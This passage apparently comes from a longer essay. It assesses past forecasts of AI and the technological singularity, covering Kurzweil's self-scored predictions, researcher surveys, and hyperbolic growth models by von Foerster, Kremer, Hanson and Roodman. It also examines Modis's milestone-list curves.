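Kurzweil is unusual in having made enough short-term predictions to have a track record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 in detail. He first scored himself 102 out of 108, according to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critical article by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum. Later, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct. Together these make up the 86% he quoted to Fortune (2017).

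Other people scored Kurzweil much lower. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong divided the book's account of 2009 into 172 predictions and recruited volunteers to judge them. Nine volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, about half of the verdicts were outright "false".

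Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one prediction. Different counts of the predictions in a single book came to 108, 147 and 172. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The score is one right out of two if the halves count as separate predictions, or none out of one if they count as a single prediction.

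The rest of the dispute is mostly about vague wording. Kurzweil had predicted eyeglasses with built-in displays that project images into the eye. He counted this as correct because a few such devices existed, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common. Rennie objects that such predictions are often false if read strictly and trivial if read loosely. In 2005, for instance, Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If that only means that people would carry smaller devices, many people already did when he made the prediction.

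Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He judged him acceptable because even 30% accuracy is far better than chance for claims this specific. But nobody knows what a well-informed person without Kurzweil's theory would have scored. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Kurzweil himself counts his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss. The cars arrived years late, and such errors are a reason to doubt his dates even if he is right about the direction of change.

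### Surveys and panels up to 2026

Surveys avoid some of this bias because the researcher chooses whom to ask. Grace has led several large surveys that asked researchers who publish at AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median year for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

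| Year asked | People asked | Event | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Machines better at every task | 2058 | 42 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 | 24 |

The median date moved almost forty years later between 1972 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier within a single year. The expected wait shrank each time, contrary to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Individual forecasts did not all move in the same direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

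Small changes in the question affect the answers more than any of these shifts. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives another odd pair of answers from the same survey. The typical respondent gave machines a 25% chance of being better than humans at every task by the early 2030s, but gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The second question is more relevant to an intelligence explosion. The shift between 2022 and 2023 is still informative, because the wording stayed the same and the date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

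Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, are just as sensitive to definitions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers a forecasting tournament in which they gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Afterward they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, under a definition that required AI to replace human labour cheaply or change the world as profoundly as that would.

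The newest large panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists the panel's experts as highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters also take part. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the median date for AGI in the panel's spring 2026 survey was 2050. The survey defined AGI as outperforming the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That should be easier than beating people at every task, yet the date is three years later than in 2023. The most likely explanation is that the panel includes different people, so the later date is not a sign that experts have become more cautious.

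Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the prediction came true.

People who follow the laboratories closely expect much earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, faster than he had estimated.

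Forecasts for a year or two ahead can already be checked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions with results on standard tests. The median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. For a test of computer-security skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and the advances they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

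In 2025, a quarter of the LEAP experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. The Millennium Prize Problems are a handful of famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026).

These results make dates around 2050 look late, but they don't establish a better date, since most work is harder to score than a test or a proof. Some experts have changed their forecasts substantially. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that the experts in the article think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Such statements are selected in the same way as those of the 1960s, because news outlets have little reason to report that an expert still expects 2050.

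### What both camps assume about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over AI is more about how technology changes over long periods than about AI itself. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society, and sceptics. Each camp has to answer three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent and whether anyone could tell, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall.

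Kurzweil's critic Theodore Modis agrees with him that each technology levels off, but expects total progress to level off too. Fisher and Severini show that Modis's assumption is no safer than Kurzweil's. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

They nevertheless think the transformationalists have more to prove, because their case needs a machine intelligence that people can recognise, a historical pattern that holds over the long term, and continued exponential progress. They conclude that accepting all this requires something closer to "faith in technology" than to science. They also suspect that the expert surveys Bostrom used in 2014 reflect the same faith, since only 31% of the people asked in the more recent one replied and most respondents came from conferences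 run by the pollsters.

That describes Kurzweil well, because he traces his curve back to the beginning of the universe. It is less fair to forecasters who use a few years of measurements to predict the next few. Human-level AI doesn't require exponential progress forever, because an S-curve that levels off above human ability would be enough. The objection to the surveys has also weakened, because Grace's later ones invited thousands of conference authors, and most groups of authors replied at similar rates.

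### The comparison with religious prophecy

Some critics go further and call the singularity a religious belief, one that sets a date for the end of the present order and promises an escape from death. Kurzweil has encouraged the comparison by calling the singularity humanity's "destiny" and by answering "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes collected her colleagues' predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Each date fell close to the predictor's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, later generalized this into the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before they die.

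Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years before or after the expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (−0.017). If the law were true, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits. A thirty-year-old who predicts a wait of twenty years does expect to live to see it, and hope of personal rescue may still influence some people, but that hope doesn't explain the dates in general.

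Another reply is that a forecaster's motive doesn't show whether the forecast is true. How the forecaster treats contrary evidence is more informative. Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish the measurements behind their dates and revise the dates when the measurements change. Kurzweil scores his own predictions generously, which is much closer to the way believers defend a prophecy.

Forecasts of AI also differ from prophecies of the end of the world in that they can help cause what they predict. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and governments that believe AGI is coming have a strong reason to race to build it first. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

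## Curves fitted to population and world output

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science* that predicted the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. But the formula had matched nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and it remained accurate for more than thirty years after publication.

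The authors took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In 1960, 66.87 years were left. Raised to the power 0.99 that is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles each time half of the remaining years go by, which makes the curve a hyperbola.

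| Date | Formula | Actual population (UN estimates, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| November 13, 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

For its first three decades, the formula's population estimates were too low. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the end date. The curve overtook the real population soon afterwards, and by 2010 it was more than 50% above the actual figure.

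TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to population growth. He did not expect an infinite number of people. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that he supposedly chose the day because it was his birthday.

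### More people, more ideas

Most animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They said little about what the cooperation consisted of.

The economist Michael Kremer supplied the missing part. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, builds the loop from three assumptions:

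1. An invention costs the same to make however many people end up using it.
2. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and technology improves twice as fast.
3. Better technology feeds more people. As Thomas Malthus argued, the population grows until each person is back near subsistence, so the gain goes into numbers rather than comfort.

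Population then grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

(dp/dt) / p = c·p

where p is population and c is a constant. This is von Foerster's curve with an exponent of exactly 1.

When knowledge feeds only on itself, it reaches infinity at a finite date only if the exponent φ, which measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more, is above 1. Kremer's loop can do so even if φ is zero, meaning that an inventor in 1900 adds no more to the stock of technology than an inventor in 5000 BC did. Better technology still allows more people, and more people means more inventors. With plausible numbers for farming, the growth rate of population then rises with population to the power of about two-thirds, which is enough to reach infinity at a finite date.

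If technology no longer affects births, and population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually settles into ordinary exponential growth of n/(1 − φ) a year, as long as φ is below 1. Kremer takes this algebra from the economist Charles Jones. If φ is a half and population grows 1% a year, technology grows 2% a year. If population stops growing, technological progress gradually slows too.

That link did break, because people had fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer meant more people. In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise slowly in the meantime, and population growth falls once incomes pass a certain level. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. To stay on von Foerster's curve, it would have had to rise to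 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020.

Von Foerster called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just over two children. The world average is now close to that, mostly because parents wanted smaller families.

### Kremer's evidence and the quality of the ancient figures

Kremer tested the feedback loop between population and technology on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, but gave no date for a singularity. Population growth was about half a percentage point a year higher for each additional billion people, and population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Growth was clearly below the fitted line only in the periods after 1970, as one would expect from his fuller model.

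Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology and supported denser populations, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania lacked several tools that mainland Australians had, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Kremer calculated that the four regions still inhabited had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in order of land area by luck.

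This is his stronger evidence, since archaeologists can check what tools people had much more easily than how many people there were. But the Old World also had horses, cattle, wheat and rice, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of a large population from that of good crops and animals.

The population series has worse problems. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled that book, acknowledged that they sometimes guessed, writing "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" in a 
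passage that Roodman quotes.

The early acceleration in population growth could come from an error in one estimate. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth speeds up from about 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% after it. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slows instead.

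Kremer answered some of these criticisms. Random errors in the figures would tend to hide his pattern rather than create it. McEvedy and Jones also seem to have believed that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, which would have biased their guesses against his pattern. He got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but long-run estimates are seldom independent of one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose figures are among the most widely used, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500.

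Garfinkel concludes that the evidence fits a one-off change as well as it fits a long trend. In the one-off account, growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years, then rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, so there is no long trend to continue.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the figures for the year 1 are indeed too uncertain to show anything, but he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for steady acceleration. The figures after 1500 are much better, and they show growth speeding up over several centuries rather than switching from one rate to another. A model with separate phases also has more adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. These are good arguments against a sudden switch, but weaker ones against a single transition lasting three or four hundred years, which would look much like the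 last part of a hyperbola on a graph.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that growth came in separate phases and that another may be coming. His data come from De Long (1998), who estimated world output by combining estimates of population and income per person. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) replaced the oldest population figures and extended the series back to two million BC, which gave 54 data points.

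In a 2000 revision of the paper, he fitted three phases of exponential growth, or modes, with a blending formula that lets each new mode take over suddenly or gradually.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Becomes the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode was roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. (For hunting, Hanson used the growth of animal brains as the earlier mode, with a doubling time of 34 million years.) If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson dated the change by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar amount of growth. Some versions of the calculation gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and others gave dates between 2067 and 2120. He concluded that a new mode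 would likely arrive within a century.

History contains only two changes from one economic mode to another. Hanson gets a third case by counting brain size, which is not a measure of output. Two or three numbers that are close together do not establish a law, and Hanson writes in the abstract of a later version that they "weakly" suggest a new mode.

The forecast also depends heavily on how he blends the phases. When he simply added exponentials, he needed four to fit the same data, and the next doubling time ranged from 18 days to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he had expected a doubling time between one month and four years.

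Hanson tested both methods by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the following century. World output grew 37-fold over that century. Simple addition gave a forecast of 35-fold, while the blending formula he prefers gave 22-fold. He took this to mean that the model is better at growth rates than at timing.

Growth since then provides another test of the model. Industry and the older economy are equally large in the model in 2020, so total growth that year should be halfway between their two rates, or about 5.5%. The world economy doubled once between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. Industry in Hanson's sense, with output doubling about every six years, has not yet arrived, and a forecast of what follows it depends on that doubling time.

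### Roodman's random histories

Most of the earlier models treat plagues, wars and lucky inventions as errors around a smooth curve. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), built them into the process of growth. He used the mathematics that financial economists apply to share prices, in which a random shock today changes the starting point for every later step. In one simulated history the economy takes off before 3000 BC, and in others it has still not taken off by AD 5000.

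His data run from 10,000 BC, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year), to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. The main equation, leaving out the random part, is

growth rate = s·y^B

where y is world output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is anything above zero. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half.

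Roodman then ran the model forward 10,000 times from 2019. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure holds only if the equation is right, as he notes, and the chance that it is wrong is much larger.

He uses a worked example to show why technology makes growth explosive. In it, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output.

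- Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output is 4.
- Investment is now four times as large, so each input grows from 2 units to 6. That is three times as much of everything, and output rises by 3 × 3, to 36.
- By the same rule, each input next grows from 6 units to 42, and output reaches 1,764.

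Standard textbook models avoid explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever people spend on it. Roodman points out that this assumption builds steady growth into the model. When he let investment affect technology as it affects everything else, the modeled economy either exploded or decayed, and under broadly plausible assumptions it usually exploded.

His model doesn't match the last two centuries well. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated growth to 1820, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Actual output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than in over 90% of the simulations when he repeated the exercise for those years. Four data points in a row since 1990 were lower than the model predicted. If the model were right, highs and lows would be scattered at random, so real growth seems to come in longer bursts and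 lulls than the model allows.

The lull is the bigger problem for the forecast. *Hyperbolic growth* quotes an argument that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to about 3.5%. Under Roodman's equation, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate. The smooth version of his curve, which ends in 2047, implies growth of about 8.5% in 2026, more than twice the actual rate.

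Roodman takes the infinities in his model as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could shoot up or crash, but he does not believe output will become infinite. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, the model's explosion turned into a collapse.

### What a good fit can establish

All of these studies found that growth was faster when world population or output was larger. That is enough to reject constant exponential growth over the whole of history, because even large errors in the ancient figures could not explain the fall in doubling time from a thousand years or more to twenty.

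The end date is much less certain than the curve's shape. Hanson's best hyperbola for world output reaches infinity in 2004, von Foerster's population curve in 2026, and Roodman's output curve in 2047. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that an end date around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17 rather than 0.99. Von Foerster's error margin of five and a half years assumed that the form of the curve was correct.

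A close fit also can't show that the cause of the growth will last. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon, with the figures available to him, could have predicted their end date to within thirty years, and they took this as a reason for confidence. Their data, which ran to 1958, showed no sign of a slowdown, and for the next ten years population grew even faster than the curve predicted. But birth rates in the richer countries had been falling since the nineteenth century, and studying why people have children would have given a forecaster a better chance of foreseeing the slowdown than fitting a more precise curve.

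The same reasoning applies to anyone who treats the present slowdown as permanent. Growth has sped up before, for reasons economists still debate. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* cautiously concludes that even people who distrust all the specific models should give explosive growth some probability.

### Turning money into researchers

The blogger Scott Alexander connected the failure of von Foerster's curve with the hopes for AI in a 2019 essay, *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. For most of history, he argued, more wealth meant more food and therefore more people, some of whom had ideas that created more wealth. In his account, humanity was on course for a singularity in the early twenty-first century until around 1960, when more wealth no longer meant more people. Societies could still send a larger share of their people to university,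 but that share has a limit.

AI might restore the missing link between wealth and the number of researchers. If a computer can do a researcher's work, a richer society can add researchers by building more computers, and their discoveries make it richer again. Alexander pointed out that the machines would only have to be as good as people and for sale in any quantity. He expected some other bottleneck to appear eventually, though perhaps only after things had become very strange.

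This explains why the old trend failed without making it irrelevant. The date is slightly early, since population growth peaked in 1968. The argument also depends on what "researcher" means. A machine that makes human scientists twice as productive gives a large one-time gain, but the number of scientists still limits research. The feedback loop works only if machines can replace scientists.

Economists can measure whether computers are replacing people, at least for the economy as a whole. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of this in American data up to about 2015. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses switch from one input to another when its price falls. If it is above 1, cheaper computers take a growing share of total spending, and the economy eventually grows as fast as computing. If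 it is below 1, computers' share of spending shrinks as they get cheaper, and the things computers can't supply limit growth.

In the simulation Nordhaus ran, with easy substitution and rapidly improving capital, growth rises slowly for decades and then extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, although workers' share of income falls towards zero. He worked out what an economy should look like as it approaches such growth, and ran six tests for those signs. Two were positive, and for these he extended the trend to the point where growth would pass 20% a year, his definition of a singularity.

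| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Growth passes 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | About 2100 |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Negative | – |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Positive | More than 100 years away |
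| Unmeasured gains show up in other industries | Negative | – |

American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and was much lower after 1970, while the price of computing fell by about half every year over the same decades. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

That seems right for the economy of 2015. It is weaker as a forecast, because he extended the two positive trends in a straight line, though they don't follow one in his own simulation. His model also leaves out the loop that Alexander described. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, notes that the rate of innovation in the model is constant. All the acceleration comes from computers replacing workers in ordinary production. Research makes up only about 3% of American output, so machines could take over much of it before capital's share of national income changed much.

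## Lists of historic milestones used as data

People can at least try to measure population and output, but no such quantity exists for technological change as a whole, so some forecasters use dates instead. They take a milestone list, a dated list of the most important events or inventions in history, and look at the gaps between entries. If the gaps keep shrinking, they conclude that change is speeding up.

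### From a list to a curve

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, merged thirteen lists of historic milestones into one. His sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis, a physicist, wrote the thirteenth list himself. He sorted the lists' 302 dates into periods that get longer further back in time. The dates formed one cluster per period, and these clusters became 28 milestones running from the Big Bang to the internet.

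A curve also needs something to plot on its vertical axis. Modis chose complexity, meaning roughly how hard the world is to describe. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the number of years until the next milestone, and then assumed that all 28 are equally important. That gives

ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is the importance (the same for every milestone) and ΔT is the number of years to the next one. The only measured quantity in the formula is the gap. About 315 years separate the Renaissance from the Industrial Revolution on his list, while 45 years separate the transistor from the internet. The transistor's milestone therefore counts as adding seven times as much complexity as the Renaissance, which includes the printing press and the scientific method.

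Modis fitted two curves to the results. In the one he calls exponential, complexity rises by a fixed factor from each milestone to the next, so each gap is a little less than half as long as the one before. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth. The projected gaps are 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 25 years. In the logistic curve, the gaps shrink to a minimum and then lengthen again, so the complexity added per milestone follows a bell shape.

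The logistic curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. Modis also thought it absurd that all future change would fit into about 25 years. But the two curves differ noticeably only at the last data point, so the better fit depends largely on the gap between the transistor and the internet.

He later added an argument from physics. Cream floating on coffee is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the swirls in between are complicated. He reasoned by analogy that the complexity of human society should rise and then fall. The analogy doesn't show when the fall would begin, and unlike a cup of coffee, the Earth receives new energy from the sun every day.

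Kurzweil used the same kind of data to argue for a singularity. His chart *Countdown to Singularity* plots the time from each event to the next against the event's distance from the present, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall along a fairly straight line from the origin of life to the personal computer, so the gaps between events shrink roughly in proportion to the events' distance from the present. Another chart in his book shows fifteen lists that follow much the same line. Fisher and Severini note that Modis's research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, so the lists are not fifteen independent confirmations of Modis's result.

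### Which information technologies are on the lists

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of about twenty "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work. Korotayev (2018) prints Panov's list and Modis's in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up a list of 24 general-purpose technologies for their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, but they were not trying to fit a curve to the whole of history.

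| Technology | Sagan, the museum and Boyer | Modis | Kurzweil's countdown chart | Panov | Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Boyer only | With early humans | Yes | – | – |
| Writing | Museum and Boyer (Sagan has the alphabet) | With the wheel | With the wheel | With the first states | Yes |
| Printing | – | With the scientific method | With the experimental method | With early manufacturing | Yes |
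| Telegraph | – | – | – | With steam and electricity | – |
| Telephone | – | 2025 list, with electricity, cars and aircraft | With electricity and radio | – | – |
| Radio | – | With electricity, cars and aircraft | With electricity and the telephone | – | – |
| Television | – | 2025 list, with radio | – | – | – |
| Computer | – | Only the transistor, with DNA and nuclear energy | Yes, with a separate entry for the personal computer | Within an "information revolution" | Yes |
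| Internet | – | With the human genome | – | Within "information globalization" | Yes |
| AI | – | 2025 list, with big data and social media | – | – | – |

Writing is the only technology that appears in some form in every column. Printing is on all four lists that people compiled to study technology or the pace of change. The telegraph appears only on Panov's list and television only on Modis's 2025 list, although both are standard examples in arguments about new media. The economists include only four of the technologies in the table.

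The lists that Modis collected from other people contain very little about modern technology. The museum's list ends with the voyage of Columbus, and Britannica's ends with the arrival of modern humans 100,000 years ago. Sagan put nearly everything since the Renaissance into a single entry. Modis said he added his own list partly because he needed data on the twentieth century, which the others had neglected. The steepest part of the curve therefore comes mostly from Modis's own choices.

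Merging several inventions into one milestone also affects the result. One entry in Modis's 2025 list, dated to about 1900, combines electricity, the telephone, radio, television, the car, the airplane, Einstein and the First World War. If he had listed the telephone (1876), radio (the mid-1890s) and the airplane (1903) separately, the gaps between them would have been about nineteen and eight years. Both are shorter than any later gap on his list, so change would have appeared fastest around 1900.

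The economists' list has more separate entries and shows less recent acceleration. It has six technologies from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including the steam engine, the railway and electricity, and seven from the twentieth, including lean production. Toyota made lean production famous as a way to run a factory with little stock or waste. The only entry for the twenty-first century is nanotechnology, which the authors expected to become a general-purpose technology eventually.

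### The forecasts that have come due

Both of Modis's curves give dates for future milestones, so they can be checked. His 2022 paper *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* gives these dates, counting forward from the internet, which he dates to 1995.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
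| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis looked for the five milestones that the exponential curve predicted and found none. He wrote that there had been many small advances, but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concluded that complexity was at its peak and would soon decline. He had already suggested in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* (2020) that the milestone due around 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

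Modis then decided that AI had arrived early. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts it as a milestone comparable to the internet and dates it to 2023. This version of the list begins with the domestication of fire and has fourteen milestones, which he distilled from 128 entries. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. Another 25 entries came from ChatGPT, which is not an independent source on history because it was trained on existing books and web pages. Modis checked and edited those entries himself.

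Even with the new entry, the milestones do not fit the exponential curve. The curve predicted five by 2021, and Modis now counts one, fourteen years after the first was due. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he calculated that the curve would produce more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Even someone who thinks AI changed the world in 2025 would struggle to name several advances that year on the scale of electricity or the internet.

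The logistic curve did better, but it had predicted a gap of 38 years after the internet and the actual gap was 28. Modis fitted the curve again with AI included. The refitted curve now puts the peak of complexity at about the time of AI, the next milestone in 2050 to 2052, and the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

The slowdown he predicts has not yet appeared in his own data. These are the gaps on the 2025 list since the Renaissance, using the dates of the main events in each cluster:

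| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance and printing | Industrial Revolution | 287 |
| Industrial Revolution | Electricity, radio and modern physics | 103 |
| Electricity, radio and modern physics | Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | Internet | 46 |
| Internet | AI | 28 |

Since fire, no gap between milestones has been longer than the one before it. The falling half of the bell curve is so far only a forecast. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) correctly says that the gaps have recently been shrinking more slowly, and he calls his method a heuristic indicator rather than a precise measure.

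A more serious problem is that the forecaster also decides what counts as a milestone. The 2025 entry for AI includes big data and social media, both of which were already widespread by 2022, when Modis said there had been no milestone for 25 years. Someone had once told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought so. If he had counted social media when it first spread, in the 2000s, the exponential curve's forecast of 2009 would have looked like a success.

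Modis had published his preference for the logistic curve twenty years earlier, so he was hardly a neutral judge of whether anything important had happened since. This probably doesn't matter for the exponential curve, which missed by so much that a supporter would have to find five events since 1995 that rank with the printing press. It could matter for the logistic forecast, which was only ten years off, because a compiler can easily move a milestone by that much. A fair test of the logistic forecast would need other people to choose the milestones, using rules written in advance.

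### Memory and equal importance

People know more about recent events than distant ones, which alone could make the entries cluster near the present even if the pace of change had been constant. Modis raised this problem himself in 2012, despite what he describes as vehement objections from the book's editor. He wrote that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

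By 2025 he had two replies. First, if a list keeps only a handful of events from 700,000 years, those events should remain important as time passes. Second, the forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onward, and people are unlikely to have forgotten an event of the highest importance from those centuries.

The second reply answers the charge of forgetting well, but if six milestones largely determine the curve, the fourteen-entry list contains much less evidence than it seems to. S-curves fitted to the early part of a process can also give wildly wrong estimates of where it will end. When Modis fitted one to world population since the time of Christ, it levelled off at 1,750 billion people. He put the uncertainty at up to 75% either way, but even the low end is more than 400 billion. A curve he fitted only to the years since 1950 gives about 9 billion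 in 2040 and little growth afterwards.

According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replied to Modis that the two men disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. A list of past milestones is poorly suited to settling that disagreement before a slowdown begins.

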